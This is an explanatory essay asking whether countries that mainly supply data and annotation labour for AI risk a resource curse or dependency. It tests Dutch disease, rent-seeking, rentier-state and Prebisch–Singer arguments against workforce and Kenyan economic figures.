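# Will countries that only supply data and labour for AI face a resource curse?

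## How countries supply data and labour to AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples that people have to supply and organise. Much of the organising is data work, which is paid work in which people prepare, label, check or moderate the data that AI systems use. Annotation is the part of data work that attaches labels, corrections or ratings to data so that a model can learn from them. A supplier country contributes to AI production mainly by providing data, data work or both, while companies elsewhere build and sell the finished systems.

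Two older theories suggest that supplying data and labour could harm a country. The resource-curse hypothesis holds that dependence on income from natural resources, such as oil or minerals, can slow growth or weaken institutions under some conditions. Economists proposed it to explain why some resource-rich countries had grown more slowly than resource-poor ones. Dependency theory, a family of theories rooted in mid-twentieth-century Latin American economics, holds that subordinate ties to richer economies shape and limit poorer ones. Dependency theorists call the economies that control technology and capital the core, and the economies that supply them the periphery. Neither theory was designed with data in mind, so applying them to AI relies on an analogy that may fail.

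### From instructions to a product

A value chain is the sequence of activities, often in several countries, that turns inputs into a product for sale. Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, prefers the term to "supply chain" because it also covers how much value each step adds. The lead firm is the company that sets the terms of the chain, which in AI is usually the developer that buys the data annotation.

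Suppose a French developer wants a model that can spot pedestrians, and needs labels on 10,000 street photographs. The batch is invented, but its route is an ordinary one. The developer starts by writing instructions: whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, how tightly a box must fit around a person, how many errors are tolerable. Lead firms impose standards of this sort whether they buy through an online marketplace or from a conventional company, according to Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*

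AI developers rarely hire annotators themselves. They send the work to an intermediary, either a business process outsourcing (BPO) company or a platform. A BPO company is an outside firm, often abroad, that takes on office tasks such as customer support, data entry or annotation. A platform posts small tasks online and treats the people who do them as independent contractors. According to Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, the main difference is that human supervisors manage the work at a BPO company, while algorithms manage it on a platform. Which route a country gets depends partly on local conditions. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) focuses on people who reach foreign clients through platforms such as Microworkers, Appen and Clickworker. In Madagascar, according to Tubaro, home internet access is so expensive that small local companies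 do most of the work from offices.

Data work may pass through several intermediaries, many of them outside the supplier country. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research group SOMO, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 data-work companies, 20 of which have their headquarters in the United States. Payment for data labelled in Nairobi or Manila can therefore pass through an American company before it reaches the supplier country.

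In our example the photographs reach an office in Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital. A worker opens one, draws a box around each person, picks a tag and submits it. A reviewer checks the boxes and sends back any that fail. The worker may not know what the boxes are for. African participants in consultations for GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study the German development agency commissioned from the Aapti Institute, said that firms hand out such tasks without explaining the dataset's purpose. This matters for upgrading, a move by a firm or country into better-paid or more skilled activities in a value chain. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, notes that firms in other industries have upgraded by building substantial relationships with lead firms, through which they learn and acquire technology. An annotator who isn't told what the work is for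 has less to learn from.

The labelled photographs go back to France, where engineers use most of them to train the model. For each photograph, the model predicts where the boxes should go, a program measures how far these are from the worker's boxes, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The engineers set aside some labelled photographs to test the model on images that were not used in training.

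Text is supplied in the same way, but workers label it differently. A worker may read two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one, and the developer then trains the model to give answers like the preferred ones. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that data-work platforms engage and manage the people who choose between its models' outputs, rate them and probe them for safety flaws. Other tasks involve specialised material. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an Agence France-Presse story, reports that people have to sort and annotate thousands of items before a model can learn to write an autopsy report.

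The developer then builds the model into a product and sells it wherever it finds customers. If a bus company in Antananarivo buys the pedestrian detector, it pays the developer's price, and the money leaves Madagascar as payment for an import, whereas the annotation fee came in as payment for an export. An ordinary annotation contract does not give the worker or the outsourcing firm a share of later sales, or the country a discount. Somebody must still check the product's output once it is in use, which Tubaro and colleagues call verification. They also describe impersonation, in which people quietly stand in for an algorithm that cannot do the task.

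### Who pays, and who owns the result

A country can supply data as well as data work. Residents generate data whenever they post, search, travel with a phone or speak to a device. Governments hold health records, identity registers, court judgments and maps. Payment and ownership differ between data work, residents' data and government data.

| What the country supplies | Who usually pays | Who receives the money | Who controls the result |
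|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected from residents | Usually nobody; the company offers a free or cheap service in exchange | Residents seldom receive any | The company that collects the data, within the limits of privacy law |
| Data held by governments | A developer or research partner, if anyone | The ministry or agency; nobody, if the data are open to all | The state keeps its records; the developer usually keeps the model it trains on them |
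| Paid data work | The developer | The intermediary, which then pays the worker | The developer |

The rows overlap. A voice recording, for example, is residents' data if an app collects it incidentally, but data work if a company pays someone to make it. GIZ describes a pilot that the ride-hailing company Uber began in September 2025, in which drivers in 12 Indian cities can take on data-labelling tasks. It also describes a similar scheme in the United States that includes recording voice samples. Government data are the closest parallel to a state-controlled oil field, because a single holder can refuse access or set a price.

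The buyer of data work almost always ends up owning the result. GIZ describes how the labour turns raw material into a proprietary asset while the workers get no share of the ownership or profits. Some points remain unsettled, including who owns partly completed work. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which data workers document their own conditions, has asked the International Labour Organization (ILO) to address this question in its proposed convention on platforms.

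The comparison with oil depends heavily on whether these payments contain rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a worker, firm or asset in its present use. If a barrel of oil sells for $80, and $30 covers every cost of producing it, including an ordinary return to investors, the other $50 is rent. An annotator who earns $2 an hour but would stay for $1.80 receives 20 cents an hour in rent. Very little of the rent produced along a supply chain may stay in the supplier country, even when the total is large.

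### Which countries supply and which build

Countries that only supply data and labour for AI are at one end of a range. A country's place on it depends on how much model-building, software and computing capacity it has alongside the data work. A country with only a handful of annotators does not count as a supplier. Pidoux and colleagues traced 17 large data-labour firms across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, and in many of those countries the work may be a very small part of the economy.

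Madagascar is mainly a supplier. Its service firms began with telephone support and later added remote sales, data entry and annotation, mostly for clients in France, the former colonial power. Tubaro ranks it second among French-speaking African countries as a provider of computing services, but the sums are modest. Tubaro and colleagues put those exports at $73 million in 2018, and data work can have been only part of that. Mining, by contrast, made up 32.2% of Madagascar's total exports in 2021. Venezuela also became mainly a supplier, but through the economic and political crisis of the mid-2010s, which pushed many people to look for income on data-work platforms.

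Kenya usually appears in the same group but fits it less well. Nairobi is a major outsourcing centre with vendors that serve Meta and the labelling company Scale AI, but Kenya also has its own software and mobile-payment companies. The grouping describes Kenya's role in producing leading AI models better than it describes the country's technology sector.

In India and the Philippines, data work is one part of a much larger service industry. India has a mature business process outsourcing sector, widespread English and many graduates. The Philippines expanded from call centres into annotation and content moderation. Some of the annotation in both countries is skilled. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, a vendor recruited 56% of the annotators in India, 24% in Nigeria and the rest in Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. More than half of the annotators in the technical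 group held engineering degrees.

China and the United States both supply data and labour for AI and build AI systems. Tubaro names them as the leading AI countries and finds the United States present at every link of the supply chain. The United States has been a source of data workers since the mid-2000s. Tubaro and colleagues cite 2018 research which found that three quarters of the workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an early task marketplace, were in the United States. Professionals now do some of this work, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports on start-ups that pay white-collar workers to teach their jobs to AI models. China also has a large annotation industry, which mainly serves Chinese developers.

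Argentina is hard to classify as either an AI producer or a supplier of labour. One ranking that Tubaro cites places it in the lower tier of the top 25 AI nations, but many educated Argentines do platform tasks alongside their main local jobs to earn dollars.

### How many people do data work

Nobody has counted the world's data workers, and only partial figures exist. Tubaro points out that current statistical classifications define neither AI nor data work well, so the amounts and the flows between countries are hard to measure.

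The most careful national estimate of the annotation workforce is for the United States, a country that builds AI. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, found that annotation gave nearly 200,000 people there some earnings in 2024 and supported another 9,000 full-time jobs. Scoop's *How AI Is Already Reshaping Working Conditions*, a report on a United Nations webinar, mentions tens of thousands of people working in moderation and annotation in India. GIZ puts the number of moderators in the Philippines in the tens of thousands. Silva notes that Amazon advertises a Mechanical Turk workforce of over 500,000 contractors worldwide.

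Estimates of the global total are even less precise. GIZ writes of "millions", while CWA, the American communications workers' union, refers to "tens of thousands" in the United States and globally, which is fewer than Oxford Economics found in the United States alone. It seems safe to assume at least hundreds of thousands of people. A few million is plausible if the count includes everyone who did a paid task in the past year, but I would not rely on a more exact figure.

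Counts of AI data workers vary partly because definitions differ. Rani and Williams, in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, separate "data workers", who label, clean and expand datasets, from "algorithmic workers", who code and fine-tune models, so a count that includes both will be higher. Only some counts include content moderators. An employee of a business process outsourcing firm may annotate images one month and answer customer calls the next. Secrecy also makes counting harder. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

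Some much larger figures count all online gig workers, including designers, translators and programmers as well as annotators. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, published in 2023, took the number of registered workers from platforms' websites and other reports where possible, and used web traffic to predict the rest. It then divided the total by 1.83, the average number of platforms on which each worker had registered. This gave an estimate of 154 million people, excluding China, of whom about 52 million were estimated to be active. A separate online survey in 17 countries led to an upper estimate of 435 million.

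That range covers online gig workers in general, although *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) presents it as an estimate of "data laborers". Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, observes that the category includes freelancing as well as micro-tasks, and that annotators are an unknown share of it. The count of gig workers also depends heavily on the definition of "active". The World Bank's own average across platforms is 37% of registered workers, but earlier studies it reviews put the active share as low as 8.6%.

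### Four tests

The resource-curse hypothesis predicts economic distortion and weaker institutions. Dependency theory predicts that subordinate roles last and that the countries in them bargain from weakness. A country could suffer one of these harms and escape the others, so the evidence has to answer four separate questions:

- Does income from data and data work distort the economy, for example by raising costs for other exporters?
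- Does that income weaken institutions, such as the tax system or a government's accountability to its citizens?
- Do supplier roles persist because holding them makes leaving harder, and not merely because the industry is young?
- Does the role reduce a country's bargaining power, both with lead firms over prices and with other governments over the rules for AI?

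## Resource-curse theory applied to data and annotation

*Institutions and the Resource Curse*, by Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, compares countries to argue that natural resources do harm only under certain conditions. Nigeria, Zambia and Venezuela are rich in resources and grew slowly in the late twentieth century, while South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had few resources and grew fast. But Botswana grew even faster on diamonds, and Norway became one of Europe's richest countries with the help of oil.

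Economists have proposed several ways a resource boom could harm a country. It could hurt other exporters, tempt people to fight over income instead of producing it, free the government from depending on taxpayers, expose the country to price swings, or make education seem less urgent. Nearly all of these start with a large income that somebody receives without much work. Annotation wages fit that description poorly, but income from government records fits it better.

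### Dutch disease

In Dutch disease, a boom in one export raises domestic costs and the real exchange rate, which causes other export industries to decline. The name comes from the Netherlands, where a gas discovery made it harder to export other goods. The standard model comes from Corden and Neary's *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (1982).

The country in the model produces energy, manufactures and services. It trades energy and manufactures at prices that world markets set. Services here are things people can only buy locally, such as haircuts or housing, so local supply and demand set their price. Corden and Neary define the real exchange rate as the price of services relative to the price of traded goods. When it rises, operating in the country becomes more expensive for exporters.

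Suppose a new technique makes energy workers more productive. Energy companies can then afford higher wages, so they hire workers away from factories and service firms, and factory output falls. This is called the resource-movement effect. Factories also shrink through the spending effect. The country has more income, and people spend part of it on services. Services such as haircuts can't be imported, so their prices rise, and service firms then offer higher wages too. Factories have to match those wages but can't raise their own prices, which the world market sets, so their output falls further.

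If only labour can move between industries, the boom always shrinks manufacturing. If capital can move as well, the result depends on how much capital each industry uses per worker, and manufacturing may grow. The boom also makes the country richer in the basic model. Losing factories does lasting damage only if they had some benefit that the model leaves out. Later models, such as Paul Krugman's from 1987, add such a benefit by assuming that factories become more productive with experience.

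Booms outside mining and oil can also cause Dutch disease. Corden and Neary mention Ireland, Japan and Switzerland, where advanced industries displaced older ones, and economists have since applied the same reasoning to foreign aid, remittances and tourism. Annotation could therefore cause Dutch disease in principle. If Nairobi's annotation companies doubled their hiring, they would compete with call centres, hotels and software firms for people who read English well and can work at a computer all day. Those employers would have to pay more or lose staff. Annotation also employs far more people per dollar than oil does, so the resource-movement effect could be stronger than in an oil boom of the same value.

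Unemployment weakens that effect. Corden and Neary show that if wages are too rigid for everyone to find work, a growing industry can hire unemployed people without taking anyone from other employers, which leaves only the spending effect. The spending effect is also weaker if foreigners own the booming industry and take the profits home, as the foreign owner of an outsourcing company might.

### How large the sector would have to be

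A rough calculation for Kenya gives a sense of scale. A 2021 study of one Nairobi outsourcing firm put average pay and benefits at $301 a month. At that rate, 100,000 annotators would earn about $361 million a year:

100,000 × $301 × 12 = $361.2 million

The figure of 100,000 is a generous assumption. Kenya's entire information and communication industry had about 153,000 wage jobs in 2025, according to the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics' *Economic Survey 2026 Facts and Figures* (2026). GDP that year was 17.6 trillion shillings, according to the same source, or about $136 billion at the year's average exchange rate. The annotators' pay would equal 0.27% of GDP, about 4% of Kenya's $8.7 billion in goods exports, and a quarter of what the country earned from tea.

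Export revenue is higher than total pay, because outsourcing companies charge clients more than they pay their staff. If they charged twice what they pay staff, the exports would be about $720 million, or 0.5% of GDP. Some of the difference would go on offices, electricity and local managers, and some might leave the country as profit.

Corden and Neary's algebra shows why the sector's share of the economy matters so much. For a small improvement in the booming industry, the proportional rise in national income is

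ŷ = θπ

where θ is the industry's share of national income and π is the proportional improvement in its productivity. If annotation made up 0.27% of the economy and became 20% more productive, national income would rise by about 0.05%. A country can't bid up the price of haircuts much with that.

The damage from Dutch disease grows with the income, so there is no exact size at which it begins. Harding and Venables (2015), in *The implications of natural resource exports for non-resource trade*, estimate that each extra dollar of resource revenue reduces a country's other exports by 74 cents and increases its imports by 23 cents. Manufacturing is hit hardest. Applying the export figure to wages is speculative, but for the 100,000 annotators it gives about $267 million in lost exports, or 3% of Kenya's goods exports. Exporters might notice a loss of that size, but an ordinary change in the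 exchange rate could easily hide it.

If annotators earned 1% of GDP, which would take about 376,000 of them at the same pay, the same rule would imply a loss of about $1 billion, more than a tenth of goods exports. That seems a reasonable point at which to start worrying. Mehlum and his co-authors' first comparison of resource-rich countries covered those with resource exports above 10% of GDP. Kenya would need nearly 3.8 million annotators to reach that level through pay alone, more than the 3.3 million wage jobs in the whole modern sector of its economy, public and private.

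A smaller economy would reach these shares with fewer workers. Higher pay for some annotators would also change the calculation, and effects within one city could appear much earlier. Even so, annotation would have to grow many times over before it could affect Kenya's economy the way oil has affected the economies of some exporters.

### Producing or grabbing

Rent-seeking is trying to capture existing income instead of creating more. In Mehlum, Moene and Torvik's model, each entrepreneur chooses between running a modern business and "grabbing" a share of the country's resource rent. A grabber might lobby for an oil licence or bribe the official who awards it.

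The choice depends on institutions, which the model reduces to a single number, λ (lambda), the amount of rent each producer receives relative to each grabber. If λ is 0, the grabbers take all the rent, and if it is 1, a producer gets as much as a grabber, so nobody gains by giving up production. A reliable court system and an honest civil service raise λ.

Everyone chooses to produce if λ is at or above a threshold:

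λ* = R / (R + Nπ(N))

Here R is the total resource rent, N is the number of entrepreneurs, and π(N) is the profit each would make if all of them produced. Suppose production would yield $5 billion in total profits. With $1 billion of resource rent, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17. With $5 billion of rent, it rises to 0.5, so institutions that were good enough before an oil discovery may not be good enough afterward.

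Below the threshold, extra rent makes the country poorer. Suppose an oil discovery adds $100 million. Entrepreneurs leave their businesses to compete for the money until grabbing pays no better than producing. If business profits were fixed, the lost profits would exactly cancel the $100 million. But businesses in the model are each other's customers, so each one that closes reduces the sales of those that remain, and the total loss is more than $100 million. Above the threshold, nobody switches to grabbing, and the country keeps the whole $100 million.

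Annotation wages barely change this threshold. If rent were 10% of pay, as in the earlier example of an annotator's wage, $361 million of pay would contain about $36 million of rent. Profits from production can be roughly gauged from Kenyan manufacturers, which alone had about $7.2 billion left in 2025 after paying for materials and staff. With these figures, the threshold would be about 0.005, and even very bad institutions would be above it.

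Wages are also hard to grab because they arrive in small amounts in thousands of bank and mobile-money accounts. Recruiters can demand bribes for jobs and managers can skim pay, but these abuses are unlikely to draw a country's best entrepreneurs away from running businesses.

Resource income can also attract grabbers when a country spends it on imports. The World Bank paper *The import channel of the resource curse*, by Arezki, Fernandes and others, describes this using firm-level import records from 53 countries. Countries that depend more on commodity exports tend to have fewer, larger importers and higher trade barriers. Domestic prices are higher where importing is more concentrated, probably because influential importers persuade governments to keep competitors out. Annotation earnings also pay for imports, but in the Kenyan example they would add little to the sums that importers already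 compete for.

### Oil, data and labour compared

The comparison with oil works better for some of the things that a country supplies than for others.

| | Oil | Residents' data | Government records | Data work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustible? | Yes | No, though data go out of date | No, though records go out of date | No, but an hour without work is lost |
| Can many buyers use it at once? | No | Yes, unless the holder restricts access | Yes, unless the state restricts access | No; a worker's hour goes to one client |
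| Concentrated or diffuse? | Concentrated in a few fields | Millions of people generate them; a few companies collect them | Concentrated in a few agencies | Spread across many workers, but often hired through a few companies |
| Who collects the rent? | Mainly the state and oil companies | Mainly the companies that collect the data | The state, or whoever controls access | Mainly the developer; perhaps a little for intermediaries and workers |
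| How easily can a buyer go elsewhere? | Easily, at the world price; a company that has drilled cannot move its wells | Easily for general data; less so for a particular population or language | With difficulty if the records are unique | Easily for simple tasks; less so for rare languages or specialist skills |

Many buyers can use the same data at once without depleting it. A country can license the same hospital scans to five developers without leaving less for later generations. But a developer that has copied the scans may never need to pay again, whereas an oil buyer has to pay for every barrel. The seller's bargaining power is therefore greatest before it hands over the first copy.

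Government records resemble oil in the ways that matter most for rent-seeking. If a developer paid a health ministry $20 million for access to records on ten million patients, and preparing the files cost $1 million, the other $19 million would be rent. The same $20 million spent on annotators' pay in Nairobi would employ about 5,500 people for a year. With rent at 10% of pay, as before, each would receive about $360 in rent.

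An official who controls the hospital records could sell a copy privately, or trade access for a job, free software or help with an election campaign. This would be harder to notice than stolen oil because the hospital would still have its files. A well-connected company could obtain exclusive access and charge other firms for it. Local entrepreneurs would then gain more from cultivating officials than from building a diagnostic tool, which is the choice between grabbing and producing that Mehlum and his co-authors describe. Under better institutions, the ministry would publish its terms, let any qualified firm apply and put the fee in the public budget, so the same records could help local producers.

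*The resource curse*, an article on which institutions matter, distinguishes two kinds of model of the curse. In one, entrepreneurs choose between production and rent-seeking, so the remedy lies in the institutions that govern private business. In the other, politicians use resource income as patronage to win re-election, so the remedy lies in the institutions that govern the public sector. Both could apply to a health database, since businesses might compete for access and a minister might grant it as a favour.

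Selling records could also make institutions worse. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) describe a "double resource curse" in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, where resources further weaken institutions that are already bad. An official who profits from secret access to records has a reason to oppose privacy laws and independent audits.

This argument is about incentives, and real health-data agreements may work differently. The scale of any effect is also uncertain. A rent of $19 million could corrupt a ministry without measurably affecting national growth.

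### The state that need not tax

Rentier-state theory is about where a government gets its money. Hossein Mahdavy gave the theory its modern form in a 1970 study of Iran, defining rentier states as countries that regularly receive substantial rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi later added that only a few people in such a country help generate the rent, and that the government is the main recipient.

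When foreign companies pay a government for oil, it can keep taxes low and still fund public jobs and subsidies. Citizens who pay little tax and receive these benefits have less reason to demand a say in how the state spends its money. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, calls this the rentier effect. He also tested a repression effect, in which resource money pays for stronger security forces, and a modernisation effect, in which growth based on oil and minerals fails to bring the social changes that tend to produce democracy. He found at least limited support for all three, although later work by Michael Herb did not find consistent evidence that rentier income harms democracy.

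Data work fails both of Beblawi's conditions, since many people do the work and the money isn't paid to the government. If taxes took 30% of the annotators' $361 million, Kenya's government would collect about $108 million, or 0.5% of its tax revenue. That money would also come from taxing citizens' wages and spending, which is the link between state and citizen that oil is supposed to break.

Selling government data would fit the theory better, because the fee could go straight to the treasury. But to match even a tenth of Kenya's tax revenue, data licences would have to bring in about $2.1 billion, or $39 per resident, every year.

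A separate argument applies rentier-state theory to the countries that collect AI income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, instead of taxes on their citizens' labour, will have little incentive to represent those citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) compares such states with Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Oman. A country that only supplies data and labour has little AI profit to tax, so its government would still need its taxpayers. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on AI services, collected in the country where people use them, which would give supplier countries some AI revenue. But if AI companies passed the cost on to their customers, the surcharge would work more like a sales tax than an oil royalty.

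### Price swings and schooling

Commodity prices can change a country's income suddenly. In 2025 the value of Kenya's coffee exports rose 35%, although its growers' coffee sales fell 7%. A state that depends on such a commodity may begin projects and borrow heavily while prices are high, then abandon half-built roads when prices fall. An unstable exchange rate also discourages companies from investing in other exports.

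Annotation doesn't have a world price that changes daily as commodity prices do. The greater danger is a sudden loss of work, because a client can end a contract, move it to another country or automate the task. Kenya's exports of titanium ores fell from 29.4 billion shillings in 2022 to 1.7 billion in 2025, as its main mine ran out of ore. An annotation industry could shrink as fast even with all of its workers still available. Those workers and their employers would suffer badly, but the government would not have built its budget around their income.

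Neglect of education is the least developed part of the analogy with data. The writer Dror Poleg gives it one sentence in *The Data Disease (and Cure)*, noting that resource-rich economies have little incentive to innovate or to invest in education and welfare. The reasoning is that oil production doesn't depend on most citizens being able to read, so a government loses little revenue by neglecting schools. Young people may also see less point in studying if they can expect a public job paid for with oil money.

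Data work depends much more on education. Annotators need to read instructions, often in a foreign language, and some have engineering degrees, so a government that wanted more of this work would have a reason to improve its schools. But graduates might spend years on tasks that use little of their training, and students might leave school early for a steady wage. Automation might also discourage study, since Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in skills they think AI will soon replace. A direct effect on school budgets seems unlikely, because Kenya's government allocated about $6.1 billion to education in 2025/26, roughly 17 times what the 100,000 annotators would earn.

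### Who proposed a "data resource curse"

Writers who have compared data with a resource curse have had different concerns. In *Big data & the public sector*, a World Bank blog post on governance from about 2019, Jim Brumby and Kai Kaiser worried mainly about waste. They described governments as rich in data and asked whether they might squander it, as some oil states have squandered oil. They compared failing to use data for the public good to needlessly burning off gas at a well. They also cited a finding that companies gain more from using their data than from selling it. They recommended that governments find out what data they hold, put someone in charge of it and protect it.

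Poleg applied the idea to China in early 2021. He suggested that cheap and abundant data, much of it from surveillance, might weaken China's institutions and economy, while countries with stronger privacy rules would have to invent techniques that needed less data. As evidence, he noted that almost two thirds of the world's leading AI researchers worked in the United States and only 11% in China. Later evidence counts against the technological part of his argument. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) describes the United States and China together as dominating the most advanced AI models. China also builds its own systems, so its experience is weak evidence about a country that only supplies data.

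Priya Vora, who heads the Digital Impact Alliance, applied the analogy to low- and middle-income countries in *Is data becoming the 21st century's resource curse?* (2022), an opinion piece for the development news site Devex. She conceded that the comparison with oil is flawed in some ways but thought it a useful reminder that abundance doesn't benefit everyone. She was concerned that companies and governments keep people's data to themselves, and she wanted people to be able to take their records to another lender, employer or clinic. Her argument is about inequality and would hold even if none of the mechanisms above applied to data.

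The most common objection is that data is nothing like oil. African Business argues that data is neither naturally scarce nor valuable in itself, and that its value comes from computing capacity, cloud systems, technical standards and human labour. Although oil also needs refining, a government can sell crude at a published world price as soon as it reaches a port, and there is no such market for a country's unprocessed data. Storing data at home may therefore not be enough for a country to capture its value, since foreign companies may still own the systems that process it.

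Rakgomo (2026), in *The new era of data colonialism*, calls data "an infinite by-product of human activity", whereas oil is a physical resource. That description generally fits clicks and searches, and it helps explain why companies rarely pay for them. It fits less well with twenty years of cancer records or recorded speech in a language with few speakers, which a developer may be unable to find elsewhere.

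A more basic difficulty is that the curse requires a windfall. Residents of supplier countries usually receive nothing for their data, and Rakgomo's own complaint is that a few multinational companies in richer countries keep the profits. Profits kept abroad can't drive up a supplier country's exchange rate, draw its entrepreneurs away from production or free its government from depending on taxpayers.

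The journalist Karen Hao objects to calling countries of the Global South "data rich". In an interview for the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she argues that the phrase reinforces a colonial relationship and makes it easier for technology companies to extract these countries' data, minerals and labour. On this view, the danger comes from the terms on which outsiders take these resources, whether or not the country has a boom.

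## Dependency theory and why suppliers may be paid little

Dependency theorists focus on the terms on which countries sell their exports. A country could export more data work every year, with no boom and no new corruption, and its customers could still receive most of the gain. Economists first made this argument about crops and metals, and later writers extended it to factories, research and personal data. Economists who study the prices of labour and data have reached some similar conclusions through different reasoning.

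### Prebisch and Singer

According to the Prebisch–Singer thesis, the prices of primary products, such as wheat and copper, tend to fall over the long run relative to the prices of manufactures. Raúl Prebisch, a former head of Argentina's central bank, and Hans Singer, a German-born economist, both worked for the United Nations when they published it in 1950. Toye and Toye (2003), in *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*, show that Prebisch relied on Singer's earlier work for evidence of the decline. The thesis contradicted the long-standing belief, held by nineteenth-century English economists, that farm produce would become more expensive relative to manufactures.

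Prebisch (1950), in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, begins with what should happen if lower costs lead to lower prices. Factories improve faster than farms, so manufactures should become cheaper relative to crops. Farming countries would then share in industrial progress by paying less for imports, and would have no need to build factories of their own. In practice, he argues, industrial countries take their gains as higher wages and profits, while their suppliers give some of their own gains away in lower prices. The difference builds up over successive business cycles:

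1. In a boom, demand outruns supply. The prices of primary products rise especially fast, because farms and mines take a long time to expand.
2. Industrial employers compete for workers, and trade unions demand a share of the profits, so industrial wages rise.
3. In the slump that follows, industrial workers resist wage cuts. Their employers can't reduce costs much at home, and the pressure for lower prices moves to the suppliers of materials.
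4. Workers on farms and in mines are less organised and can't hold on to their earlier gains. Primary products end the cycle cheaper, relative to manufactures, than they began it.

Stronger farm unions would not be enough to change this. If suppliers' incomes didn't fall, unsold stocks would pile up in the industrial countries, and factories there would cut production and order less from suppliers. The lost sales would then force suppliers' incomes down anyway.

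Prebisch gives an example in which raw materials and manufacturing each contribute half of a finished product. Output per worker rises by 20% in primary production and by 60% in industry, or 40% on average. If prices fell in line with costs, both groups could buy 40% more finished goods. If instead industrial incomes rise by 80%, which is more than industrial productivity, and primary producers' incomes rise by only 20%, finished goods become about 7% more expensive. Industrial producers can then buy 68% more of them and primary producers only 12% more, although total output is the same in both cases.

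Prebisch and Singer also thought that technical progress shifts demand towards industry. For example, people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. Prebisch's price series, drawn from British trade statistics, fell by about 36% between the late 1870s and the late 1930s. But it did not account for improvements in the quality of manufactures, and economists still dispute the long-run trend.

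The bargaining part of the argument applies to AI fairly well. An engineer at a leading developer can demand a share of its success or leave for a rival, but few annotators in Nairobi or Manila can do either. The part about business cycles is harder to apply, because the annotation industry is too young to have been through many slumps.

### Terms of trade and hours of work

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. Economists usually set both prices at 100 in a base year and calculate

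T = (Pₓ / Pₘ) × 100

where Pₓ is the index of export prices and Pₘ is the index of import prices. A fall in T means that each unit of exports buys fewer imports.

Suppose a country sells image labels for 5 cents each and buys AI subscriptions for $20 a month. It has to sell 400 labels to pay for one subscription. An annotator who completes 40 labels an hour brings in $2 an hour, so the subscription costs ten hours of work. Better software then lets annotators complete 80 labels an hour, and competition among outsourcing firms pushes the price of a label down to 2.5 cents. The export index falls to 50 while the import index stays at 100:

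T = (50 / 100) × 100 = 50

The country now has to sell 800 labels for each subscription. But an hour's work still brings in $2, and a subscription still takes ten hours of work to buy. The annotators are no poorer than before, but they have gained nothing from doubling their output, because the buyer received the whole improvement as a lower price.

The terms of trade can therefore halve without making anyone in the supplier country worse off, and they can also improve while the price of labels falls. If competition among developers cut the subscription to $5, T would be 200, and two and a half hours of annotation would pay for a month's subscription. Some developers already release models that others can use for free. Foster mentions Meta's LLaMA and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which companies can download and adapt under fairly permissive licences, although they still need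 computers to run them. Prebisch's argument is weaker in such a market because it depends on sellers in the core keeping their gains.

### Abundant labour

In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954), the economist Arthur Lewis explained cheap tropical exports by surplus labour rather than by unions or business cycles. He observed that many poor countries had more people in farming, petty trade and casual work than those activities needed. A plantation could hire as many of them as it wanted for slightly more than they could earn elsewhere, so its wages depended on that alternative income and not on how much it produced.

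In his example, a day's work produces three units of food or three of steel in the richer country, and one unit of food or one of rubber in the poorer country. The countries trade steel for rubber, and each grows its own food. The table shows what happens when the poorer country becomes three times as productive at one activity.

| A day's work in the poorer country produces | Daily wage there | One unit of steel buys |
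|---|---|---|
| 1 food or 1 rubber | 1 food | 1 rubber |
| 1 food or 3 rubber | 1 food | 3 rubber |
| 3 food or 1 rubber | 3 food | ⅓ rubber |

When rubber workers become more productive, rubber becomes cheaper and the steelmakers benefit. Rubber becomes more expensive when farmers become more productive, because plantations then have to pay more to attract workers away from the farms. Lewis thought this explained the poverty of sugar workers, who still went barefoot and lived in shacks even though sugar output per acre had about tripled in 75 years.

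Applied to image labelling instead of rubber, Lewis's model implies that faster annotation software would do little for annotators' pay, while better jobs in shops, on farms and in local offices would raise it by giving annotators other work to choose from. One country might not be able to raise pay this way on its own, since Lewis expected employers to move to places where labour was still abundant. That risk is greater in annotation than on plantations, because a client can move a batch of photographs from Nairobi to Manila in an afternoon.

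Lewis thought export industries still helped poor countries by providing jobs and tax revenue and by gradually using up the surplus of workers. That surplus is also smaller for some kinds of data work than for others. A city may have thousands of unemployed school-leavers who can draw boxes around pedestrians, but it won't have as many unemployed radiologists.

He also made an exception for scarce natural resources. Land suitable for sugar was plentiful, but mineral deposits and good cocoa land were scarce, so the price of minerals or cocoa could rise as far as demand allowed. Peasants who owned the scarce land might become rich, but labourers who worked it for somebody else would earn about the same as before.

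### Growth within dependency

In the 1960s, dependency theorists turned these arguments about trade into a broader account of why poor countries stayed poor. Some, such as the Marxist economist Andre Gunder Frank, thought that the core drained wealth from the periphery and that ties to the core therefore blocked development. Others saw that Brazil and Mexico were industrialising even though their economies were dependent.

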